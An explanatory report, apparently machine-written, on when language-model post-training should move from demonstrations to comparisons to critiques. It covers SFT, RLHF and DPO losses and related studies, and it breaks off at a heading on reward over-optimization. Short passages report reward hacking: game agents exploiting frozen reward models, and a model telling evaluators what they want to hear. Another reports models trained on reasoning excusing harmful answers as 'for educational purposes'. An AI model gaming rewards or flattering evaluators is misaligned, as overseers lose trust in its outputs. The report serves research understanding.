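# When to shift a language model's training from imitation to comparison to critique

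## What are imitation, comparison and critique, and where did their usual order come from?

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across a very large amount of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any document, but it doesn't reliably answer questions helpfully or correctly. Developers train it to do so in post-training, mostly with three kinds of feedback. A demonstration is an example answer for the model to reproduce. A comparison is a judgment that one answer is better than another. A critique is a written statement of what is right or wrong in an answer, and why. People used to write nearly all of this feedback, but AI systems now write much of it.

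The usual order is demonstrations first, then comparisons, then critique. A developer still has to decide when to make each change, called a switch point. Moving on from imitation too early may mean that all the comparisons are between poor answers, while moving on too late keeps the model limited to what its demonstrators could do.

### One prompt, three kinds of feedback

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) includes an example that can illustrate imitation, comparison and critique. The prompt is a short story about a quiet king, told by someone who went adventuring with him. Its last words reveal that the king is Steve, the player's character in the video game Minecraft. The task is to summarize the story's setting.

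For a demonstration, a person writes an answer from scratch, such as "The story takes place in a kingdom inside the game Minecraft." For a comparison, a person reads two finished answers. The first places the story in a medieval kingdom, and the second is identical except that it adds "in the video game Minecraft". The person marks the second as better. For a critique, the person sees only the first answer and writes, "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." A person or a model can then use that critique to revise the first answer into the second.

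The comparison shows which answer the person preferred, but not why. The preferred answer names the game, but it is also longer. The critique shows immediately which of these differences mattered to the person. Without it, we would need many more pairs to find out.

Critiques also take longer to collect than comparisons. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) had the same annotator write an ideal summary, choose between two model-written summaries and criticize a third for each of several thousand Reddit posts. On average, the ideal summary took 196 seconds, the choice 62 and the critique 183. A human critique is therefore nearly as slow to produce as a demonstration, which is one reason to use a model as the critic. The choices were also noisy, with two annotators agreeing on the better summary only 70% of the time in a sample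 of ten posts.

Kinds of feedback differ in how much they convey as well as in what they cost to collect. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, a paper on robot learning, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options and ask which goals would explain that choice. A comparison is a choice between two options, and in their simple setting it rules out half of the possible goals. A demonstration is a choice from everything the person could have done, so it rules out more goals. An instruction in words picks out a whole group of acceptable behaviours. But a demonstration is this informative only if the demonstrator chose the best of all the options, which a hurried or unskilled person may not have done.

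### The loss functions

Training on demonstrations goes by the name of supervised finetuning, or SFT. It adjusts the model to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ its demonstration, $\mathcal{D}$ the collection of such pairs, $\theta$ the model's adjustable parameters, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ the probability the model assigns to $y$ given $x$. $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The loss falls as the demonstrations become more probable.

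That probability is the product of the probabilities of the demonstration's tokens (words or pieces of words), each predicted from the demonstration's earlier tokens. In use, the model has to continue from its own output instead. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this mismatch as a persistent weakness of imitation, because small errors lead to situations that no demonstration covers, where the errors compound. It also recasts SFT as an unusual kind of reward training, in which only the exact demonstration is rewarded and even a good paraphrase gets nothing. The reward is larger when the model assigns the demonstration a lower probability.

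Comparisons need a way of turning verdicts into numbers. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer to a prompt has a hidden score, and that a person choosing between an answer with score $s_1$ and another with score $s_2$ prefers the first with probability

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}} = \sigma(s_1 - s_2),$$

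where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give an even chance. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points 95%. Only the difference counts: adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing, so comparisons never reveal whether both answers are good or both bad.

The classic method then trains a second network, the reward model $r_\phi$ with parameters $\phi$, to give each answer a score that predicts the verdicts. Writing $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the other, it minimizes

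$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

with $\mathcal{D}$ now a collection of judged pairs. After that, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its own answers score well:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

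The second term penalizes the model for drifting from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The KL divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and without the penalty the language model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

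Their own contribution was to remove the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the best model gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving that for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$, a sum over all possible answers, depends only on the prompt. Since Bradley-Terry uses only differences between answers to the same prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO). Write $\rho_\theta(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for how far training has raised an answer's log-probability above the reference model's. The loss is then

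$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ again averages over the judged pairs.

Direct preference optimization trains a model to make the preferred answer more probable, and the other answer less probable, relative to the reference model. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly count more in each update. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. They tested the method on sentiment, summarization and dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters.

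In practice, these formulas follow the usual order, because the reference model is normally the SFT model. When no SFT model exists, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training a substitute on the preferred answers as if they were demonstrations. The exact solution also suggests a reason to start with imitation. That solution multiplies the probabilities that the reference model already assigns, so an answer with probability zero stays at zero, and making a one-in-a-million answer common requires a reward roughly $14\beta$ higher than that of ordinary answers. But the mathematics requires only some reference model, and a base model would satisfy it if it had enough coverage, meaning that it already gave enough probability to good answers.

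### Four uses of critique

Critique has no loss function of its own, so it has to be converted into a form a model can be trained on before it can change the model. There are four common ways to do this.

The first use of critique is to help a judge. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI used SFT on human-written critiques to train models to point out flaws in summaries. People who read these critiques while checking a summary found about 50% more flaws. If critiques were used this way in training, the model that wrote the answer would receive only the judge's verdict, as an ordinary comparison or score.

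A critique can also be used to produce a revision for a model to imitate. Scheurer and colleagues gave a 175-billion-parameter model a summary of a post and a human critique of that summary, and had it write five revisions. They then had the same model choose the revision that best incorporated the critique, and used that revision as a demonstration. The training data contain the post and the chosen revision but not the critique.

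In the third use, the critique is the reasoning that a judge model writes before it gives a score or a choice. *Sailing by the Stars*, a 2025 survey, covers judges that grade a single answer and judges that choose the better of two. *MM-RLHF* (2025), which deals with models that handle images as well as text, splits the judge into a part that writes the critique and a part that uses it to assign a score.

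A judge can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, so *EnGRICH* (2026) also tests the reasoning. GPT-5.5 turns a human annotator's remarks into a checklist of three to seven points and matches the judge's claims against it. The score is $2M/(a+h)$, where $M$ is the total strength of the matches, $a$ the number of claims and $h$ the number of points on the list. Extra claims that match nothing on the list therefore lower the score. A judge that makes six claims, three of which fully match points on a list of four, scores 0.6.

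Last, the critique may be the text that the model learns to predict. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows a model a question, mostly from mathematics, with an answer that may be wrong, and trains it to reproduce a critique by GPT-4o. With $c$ for the critique, the loss is SFT with a new target:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,c)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(c\mid x,y)\big].$$

The purpose there is to train a model that answers better. *Align Anything* (2024) uses the same loss for a different purpose, to train a critic whose comments guide another model's revisions.

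Training a model to write both critiques and revisions can work less well than training it on revisions alone. When Scheurer and colleagues trained the 175-billion-parameter model on 5,000 revisions, human evaluators preferred its summaries to human-written ones 36% of the time. When they trained it to produce the critique and then the revision, the figure fell to 26%. They suspect that limits of their model, data or settings caused the drop, and the result is a single comparison on one task. Even so, a training plan that adds a critique stage needs to specify whether the model will learn to write the critiques or only the revisions.

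### Checkable rewards and on-policy learning

Some tasks need no judge because a program can check the output. It can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code against tests. The result, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, is a checkable reward, and it can replace $r_\phi$ in the reinforcement learning objective. Checkable rewards can also be used to generate comparisons. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's book on RLHF, describes pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one and labelling the correct one as preferred. In this report, "reward training" means learning from comparisons or from checkable rewards.

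Training methods also differ in whose answers the model learns from, whatever the kind of feedback. Learning is on-policy when the model has just produced the answers itself, and off-policy when they come from elsewhere. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) organizes its whole survey around this distinction. SFT on other people's answers is off-policy, as is DPO in its common form, which trains on a fixed set of pairs. Reinforcement learning with fresh samples is on-policy. Off-policy data can show a model something it would hardly ever produce, such as the word "Minecraft" in the summary above. On-policy training corrects the mistakes the model makes, but it has nothing to reinforce until the model samples a good answer.

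People use the term "on-policy" more loosely for preference data. Lambert notes that it often means only that the answers came from the same family of models, for example from an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the model saved at one point in its training). Either way, moving from SFT to reinforcement learning usually changes both the kind of feedback and the source of the answers, so an experiment that finds a benefit doesn't by itself show which change produced it.

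Much of the recent evidence on when to switch comes from training models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics with checkable rewards. There are good reasons not to apply it directly to training on human comparisons. A test checks answers against a fixed standard, whereas a comparison only ranks the answers on offer. Lambert points out that the preferred answer need not be correct, and that every answer in a set may be wrong. Human judgments also carry biases, such as a preference for long or flattering answers, which training can pass on to the model. And a learned reward model becomes less reliable as the language model's answers move away from the ones people judged. An answer key doesn't have this problem, though a model can still exploit a badly designed test. More steps of reward training may therefore be safe with an answer key but harmful with a reward model, and the best time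 to start could also differ.

### Where the order came from

The sequence began with comparisons alone, in work on simulated robots and video games, and took shape before anyone applied it to chatbots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addressed tasks for which nobody can write down a reward. People can recognize the desired behavior in these tasks but can't necessarily demonstrate it, as with a robot that has many joints and an inhuman body. The paper used comparisons instead of numerical scores because people gave comparisons more consistently.

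Their agents started untrained. A person watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices using the Bradley-Terry model, adjusted to assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. Meanwhile, the agent learned to maximize the predicted reward. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on most of the simulated robotics tasks. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips.

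Timing mattered even when comparisons were the only feedback. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

A year later, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added demonstrations before comparisons to address two problems. An untrained agent explores badly, so its clips look much alike and a person's choice between them provides little useful information. Comparisons also provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour. But imitation alone cannot take an agent much beyond its demonstrator, so the agent first copied an expert and then improved through comparisons.

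Adding about 1,000 comparisons to the demonstrations beat pure imitation in seven of nine Atari games. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance, but their effect varied widely by game. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which demand long exploration, comparisons without demonstrations produced no progress. In most of the other games, demonstrations made no significant difference, and in Enduro, where the expert played rather poorly, they hurt performance. These results fit well with the stated reason for using demonstrations, which is that they help where the agent would otherwise never reach anything worth comparing.

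The switch from imitation to comparison was only partial, because the expert's moves stayed in the training data throughout and the loss kept a term that favoured them. Ibarz and colleagues tried phasing out that term during training, but list this change among the ideas that brought no significant improvement.

Most of their comparisons came from a program that consulted the game's score, which let them measure how human judgments differ from a checkable standard. In most games, human feedback and the program's feedback worked about equally well. Human feedback was clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and better only in Beamrider. Some of the gap came from error and some from people judging by a different goal. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, people marked the agent down for dying, which the score does not do. The team also froze finished reward models and trained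 new agents on them. In three games the new agents found loopholes in the reward model, and the predicted reward climbed while the true score collapsed. The experiments used small networks playing games, so the numbers don't measure anything about language models, but they directly show the gap between a learned reward and a real one.

Language-model developers adopted the sequence of SFT, reward model and reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's InstructGPT made it familiar in 2022. The step towards critique appears in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (August 2022), which Jan Leike, an author of both game papers, wrote with two others. It proposes training AI systems with human feedback, training them to help people evaluate, and training them to do alignment research. It goes beyond human feedback because that method "assumes that humans can accurately evaluate" what the systems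 do. That assumption weakens on harder tasks, such as finding every flaw in a large codebase, and a model might then learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear. It suggests, among other remedies, a model that writes critical comments on its own outputs, and cites the 50% gain in flaws found as evidence.

Ibarz and colleagues put imitation first because of the learner's early limits, whereas OpenAI brings in critique because people will no longer be able to judge some tasks unaided. The first limit depends on the model's coverage and the second on how hard the task is for the person checking it, so a model could meet them in either order. In OpenAI's plan, the critic assists people as they continue to judge, so critique is not a successor to comparison. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published that December, placed model-written critiques and revisions before the comparisons. OpenAI also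 warns that using AI to help with evaluation could amplify subtle biases or inconsistencies in the assistant.

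## What does imitation give a model, and what do comparisons add?

Demonstrations can quickly teach a base model to present its answers consistently, which is one of the things it lacks. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tried to train an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on an arithmetic card game with checkable rewards and no demonstrations. Every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling replies, and the scoring program could not extract an answer from them. Training with the same kind of reward succeeded once the model had imitated some demonstrations. A few demonstrations may be enough, since the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes work in which just ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved a model's reasoning. Such examples can hardly teach sound reasoning, so the model probably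 learned the form of a worked answer.

Demonstrations also make rare behaviour common enough for a reward to reinforce it. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded models only for producing one exact line from a film. Models that had first imitated the line learned quickly. A 7-billion-parameter base model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for some 40 steps and then learned it. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. A reward that gives partial credit for near misses can also teach a model something it almost never does at first.

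Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found in *Select and Improve* that the choice of demonstrations can matter long after imitation ends. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model an invented arithmetic with eleven symbols. Some problems ask for the result of a series of operations and are easiest to solve by working forwards, while others give the result and ask for the starting number, which is easiest to find by working backwards. Some versions of the model imitated only forward solutions, some only backward solutions, and some a mixture.

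After SFT, all these models solved about 80% of the easy problems. Training with checkable rewards on harder problems then took the mixed models to at least 95%, while the forward-only models stalled near 60% and the backward-only models near 50%. The mixed models had at first picked a method at random, and they learned from the reward which method suited which problem. No model came up with a method that was missing from its demonstrations. Accuracy at the end of imitation was therefore a poor guide to what reward training could achieve, which is a problem for anyone using it to choose when to switch.

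### How copying errors add up

Small copying errors can compound once a model has to continue from its own output. Ross and Bagnell proved a bound on the resulting cost for agents that copy an expert's moves, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose that a task takes $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost. If the learner $\hat\pi$ departs from the expert $\pi^*$ with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations that the expert meets, then

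$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

One factor of $T$ appears because the learner has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, and the other because that mistake can spoil every remaining step. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the extra penalty can be as high as 10. It would be about 0.1 if each mistake affected only its own step.

Some problems really do behave this badly. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes is

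$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{t}}{2}.$$

Each term is the chance that output number $t$ is wrong when one slip makes every later output wrong until another slip cancels it. With the same numbers as before, the sum is about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), has the expert teach the learner in the situations that the learner itself gets into:

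1. Train the learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the expert's answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and go back to step 2.

After a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to $uT$, at least one of the resulting learners satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1).$$

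Here $\epsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best single policy, averaged over the situations that the successive learners reached, and $O(1)$ is a term that doesn't grow with $T$. The quantity $u$ is the most that one wrong move can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$. When a mistake can't be corrected, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the extra cost can again grow quadratically.

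It isn't clear how much of this applies to text. Many sentences can continue an answer well, so a departure from the demonstration need not be a mistake. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) also argue in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that a language model can only add words to what it has written, so practice in situations it gets itself into won't teach it to recover from errors unless it can backtrack. Models that write out long chains of reasoning can do this by noticing an error and starting again, which suggests that DAgger's logic fits them better than it fits models that give short answers.

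DAgger would also take a lot of human work for language models, because people would have to keep completing the model's half-written answers. Comparisons between the model's own answers still give feedback on text the model wrote, but they take less effort because people only have to read and choose.

### Llama 2 stops collecting demonstrations

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta moved its effort from demonstrations to comparisons partway through building a chatbot. The team began with public instruction data, then set aside millions of outside examples because a few thousand carefully written ones worked better. It stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540. By then it had compared people's answers with the SFT model's by hand on 180 examples, and was surprised to find that the model's were often just as good. The team concluded that annotators' time would be better spent on comparisons,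 and went on to collect 1,418,091, more than fifty for every demonstration.

Many on the team had expected to prefer demonstrations because each one carries a denser signal, but they changed their minds for two reasons. First, a model trained on demonstrations copies careless writers along with good ones, and the team thought annotators differ less when they compare answers than when they write them. Second, such a model cannot write better than the best of those writers, whereas people can judge answers they could not have written themselves.

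The new comparisons arrived in weekly batches and used answers from the latest versions of the model, to keep the reward model accurate. So the switch changed the source of the answers as well as the kind of feedback.

People judged when to switch models of up to 70 billion parameters by reading 180 examples, without a measured threshold. The check is still sensible, because once a model's answers are about as good as the demonstrations, it has little left to learn from copying more demonstrations of the same quality.

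### How much comparisons added

OpenAI had measured the gain three years earlier on a narrower task, writing short summaries of Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) saw two faults in using imitation for this task. The SFT loss doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym, and it pushes the model to copy bad demonstrations as well as good ones.

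Their demonstrations were about 123,000 summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. After SFT, the team collected about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries, fitted a reward model to them, and trained the SFT model further with reinforcement learning. Labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter comparison-trained model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only by imitation. Some of the gain came from the comparison-trained models writing longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered their scores by about five points, and length explained about a third of the gap between imitation and comparisons at 6.7 billion parameters. Even after the adjustment, people preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter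 comparison-trained model's summaries to the users' own about 65% of the time. The improvement also carried over to news articles, where the models trained on Reddit comparisons wrote summaries nearly as good as the reference summaries without any training on news.

These figures measure the value of adding comparisons to demonstrations, not the value of replacing one with the other at equal cost. The demonstrations, which were summaries written by Reddit users, were also fairly weak. Labelers gave the top mark to only 23% of them and 20% of the 6.7-billion-parameter SFT model's summaries, compared with 45% for the model of the same size trained on comparisons. Imitation had achieved roughly what it could with these examples, so better ones might have narrowed the gap.

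InstructGPT (2022) applied the same sequence to the varied instructions people sent to OpenAI's models. It used about 13,000 prompts for demonstrations and 33,000 for comparisons. Labelers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they chose InstructGPT's answers about 85% of the time. These results combine the effects of imitation and comparisons, because GPT-3 had received neither.

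Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) separates the two more cleanly. Its researchers trained models of up to 52 billion parameters either on comparisons or by imitating only the good answers, then tested how well each model could tell better answers from worse. When answers varied by degrees of quality, comparisons worked much better, and their advantage often grew with model size. When answers were simply right or wrong, as with code that passes or fails its tests, the two methods performed and scaled about equally. The study measured how well models recognize good answers, not how well they write them, but it suggests that comparisons add more on tasks such as summarization and conversation than on tasks with a clear correct answer.

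### Why judging may be easier than producing

It is strange that a reward model helps at all, because it learns from the same comparisons that DPO uses directly. It can't contain any information about people's preferences that those comparisons lack, and sampling new answers from the language model doesn't add any.

Swamy and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the reward model makes no difference. Suppose that the reward model and the language model are equally flexible, in the sense that the possible reward functions are exactly the log-probabilities $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ of the possible language models. Leave out the reference model for simplicity, and let reinforcement learning find

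$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] + \mathbb{H}(\pi),$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward function that best fits the comparisons and the entropy $\mathbb{H}(\pi)$ measures how widely the model spreads its probability. The solution gives each answer a probability proportional to $\exp(\hat r(x,y))$. But $\hat r$ is the log-probability of some language model $\pi'$, so $\exp(\hat r)$ is just $\pi'$, and reinforcement learning returns $\pi'$. Fitting a language model directly to the comparisons would have selected $\pi'$ too. The authors prove a similar result for DPO with a reference model.

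In practice the two routes gave different results. The team trained models from the open Pythia series, which have at most 12 billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts. Both routes started from the same SFT checkpoint and used the same human comparisons and DPO loss. One trained directly on the comparisons. The other used them to fit a reward model, sampled 25 answers to each prompt from the language model, and trained on the answers that the reward model ranked highest and lowest. With GPT-4o as the judge, the route through the reward model did better by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap stayed about the same when the team used less of the data.

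They then tested several possible explanations:

- **Extra training examples make the problem easier to optimize.** Nearly tripling the number of training examples, using new prompts labelled by the reward model, brought almost no improvement.
- **Reward models make better use of varied data.** The advantage remained when every answer in the comparisons came from a single SFT model.
- **The reward model keeps the language model closer to its starting point.** Both routes used the same penalty for drifting, and the gap was still there.
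- **Reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers.** They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, and that advantage needs explaining too.

The remaining explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Simple functions take fewer examples to learn, so a model can learn to judge summaries well from fewer comparisons than it would need to learn to write them well. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among the language models that would do well under some simple judge. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the language model picked out good summaries nearly as well as one of equal size.

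The hypothesis also predicts that the advantage should disappear when writing a summary is about as easy as judging one. The team tested this first by cutting the summaries to two words, and the reward model then improved the results by at most about one percentage point. In a second test, they scored summaries by their overlap with one particular human-written summary. A judge needs to know that summary to score the overlap, and anyone who knows it can write it out. The reward model brought no gain in this test, even though the scores had not reached a ceiling, since a further round of direct training still raised them slightly.

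The two-word test used GPT-4o instead of human judges, but that change alone can't explain the result, because the reward model had helped in an earlier experiment with GPT-4o's judgments. The evidence still comes from one kind of task. More importantly for the choice between imitation and comparisons, both methods started from comparisons. The experiments help explain why it is useful to learn a reward model first, but they don't measure how comparisons perform against good demonstrations.

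### When a strong teacher is enough

By early 2024, many open models learned first from demonstrations by GPT-3.5 and then from comparisons by GPT-4, a stronger model. The second step usually improved the models clearly. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues suspected that this improvement came from using a stronger model and had little to do with the kind of feedback.

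To test this, they trained several base models, including Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models, on a fixed set of user prompts. In the standard recipe, each model imitated GPT-3.5's answers on 10% of the prompts and then learned by DPO from GPT-4's comparisons on the other 90%. This often beat imitating GPT-3.5 on every prompt by more than ten percentage points. But for every base model, imitating GPT-4 on every prompt did at least as well as the standard recipe. Using GPT-4 for both the demonstrations and the comparisons brought little or no gain over imitation alone. Results were similar with Claude in GPT-4's role.

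The authors call this a mismatch between teacher and critic, although their "critic" only picks the better answer, so this report would call it a judge. When the judge is stronger than the teacher, comparisons add knowledge of quality that the demonstrations lacked, but when the two are equally strong, the demonstrations already provide much of that benefit. The result is more striking because the same model judged both the training answers and the final ones, which favoured comparisons.

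They illustrate one possible mechanism with a simple simulation. There are 100 possible answers, ranked from worst to best. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Training on comparisons between its own answers improves the student, but few of those answers are good enough to reinforce, so it ends up with a lower average reward than if it had copied the teacher. A student that already produced some answers above the 80th percentile might do better with comparisons. The simulation gives a reason to delay comparisons while the model's answers are far worse than the best available demonstrations.

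Poor answers in the comparisons only partly explain why Llama 7B gained little from GPT-4's comparisons. The base model mattered far more than the source of the answers. When the researchers gave Llama comparisons between answers from Mistral 7B, a stronger model, its win rate against an older GPT-3 model rose only from 45.0% to 47.6%. Mistral 7B still reached 68.5% when given comparisons between Llama's answers, close to the 71.1% it reached with its own.

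Sharma and colleagues warn against extending their result to human feedback. A strong language model can write a good answer about as easily as it can judge one, and judging may even take more computation because the model has to read two answers. For people, writing a detailed answer takes time and sometimes knowledge they lack, and annotators working at scale may have little reason to make the effort. Yet the same people may recognize and prefer a detailed answer. In this sense, people are often weaker as teachers than as judges. The Reddit summaries fit this pattern well, since training on people's comparisons produced summaries that people preferred to human-written ones.

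### Does imitation memorize while rewards generalize?

Even when imitation matches reward training on familiar tasks, it may leave a model less able to handle new ones. Chu and colleagues made the best-known case for this, using checkable rewards and the same 11-billion-parameter Llama model as before. In their card game, the model combines the values of four cards to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and then had to use ones such as "left". Other tests kept the rules but changed the colour of the cards or moved the routes to new cities.

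After an initial round of SFT, some copies of the model continued with imitation and others trained with rewards. For the tests with new rules, both kinds of training used the same amount of computation. The table shows success rates, except for navigation with new directions, where it shows the share of individual steps the model got right.

| Test under changed conditions | After initial SFT | After more SFT | After reward training |
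|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, new card values, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, new card values, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, new directions, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, new directions, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card game, new card colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

More imitation made the model worse in every test, and reward training made it better, but the size of the difference varied greatly. With new card values, reward training added only three or four points, and the model still failed most of the time. The gain also depended on letting the model read the checker's response and try again. In the text version of the card game, ten rounds of checking improved performance under the new rule by about 6 points, while a single round improved it by only half a point.

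Researchers disagree about what causes the damage. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) attributes it to the SFT loss itself, noting that the pattern held even when the demonstrations contained errors. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text, points to the training data and proposes filtering it to narrow the gap. Chu and colleagues' demonstrations all followed a single rule, so a model could imitate them perfectly without using the rule in the prompt. The survey on SFT for reasoning mentions later work in which models trained on demonstrations with worked reasoning and more varied prompts generalized even better than models trained with rewards.

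Training time also affects how well imitation generalizes. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. One pass through the data gave the usual result: a large gain in mathematics and small gains or losses elsewhere. But when they continued for eight passes, performance on several other tasks fell, recovered and then rose above the base model's. By the end, the score on a test of graduate-level science had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%, and on a coding test from 37.5% to 55.1%. Testing the model only during the dip would have suggested that imitation does not generalize.

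The recovery was not automatic. Low-quality solutions cut the coding score to 20.4%, and weaker models tended to copy the length of the solutions without gaining much from the reasoning in them. Training on long worked solutions also made models more willing to answer harmful requests, sometimes after generating justifications such as "for educational purposes". These experiments compare imitation with the base model, so they show that imitation can generalize, but not whether it generalizes as well as reward training.

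In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly compared imitation with reward training on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training on mathematics with checkable rewards raised the model's average score on twelve other reasoning tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Imitating one correct solution per problem matched reward training in mathematics but fell short on the other tasks. However, the comparison was uneven because reward training had sampled eight answers to each problem. Imitating as many correct solutions as reward training had seen, about 39,000, nearly closed the gap. Adding some 98,000 solutions with wrong final answers brought the two methods level, perhaps because many of the steps were sound.

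Larger sets of solutions included more of the rare methods, which may be why they helped. This agrees with Krishnamurthy and colleagues' finding that a model can later choose only among methods it has already been exposed to. Some of the gap may also come from formatting. On a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, several of the models that had imitated one solution per problem scored between 1% and 4%, well below chance, while the reward-trained model scored 46%. Scores that low suggest the scoring program often failed to find an answer to mark.

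With the larger training set, imitating the best mixture of solutions generalized better than reward training. Ninety percent of that mixture came from the reward-trained model, and the rest from a larger Qwen model. A developer repeating this result would first have to run reward training to get most of the demonstrations.

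## Where do comparisons fail, and do AI-written critiques help the judge?

Training on comparisons can make a model better than the people who wrote its demonstrations, but only up to a point. A language model trained against a reward model can drift towards answers that the reward model scores too highly. More comparisons make the reward model more accurate, but they don't help if the judges can't tell which answer is right. Critiques might then help them, provided the critic is reliable enough.

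### Over-optimizing a reward model

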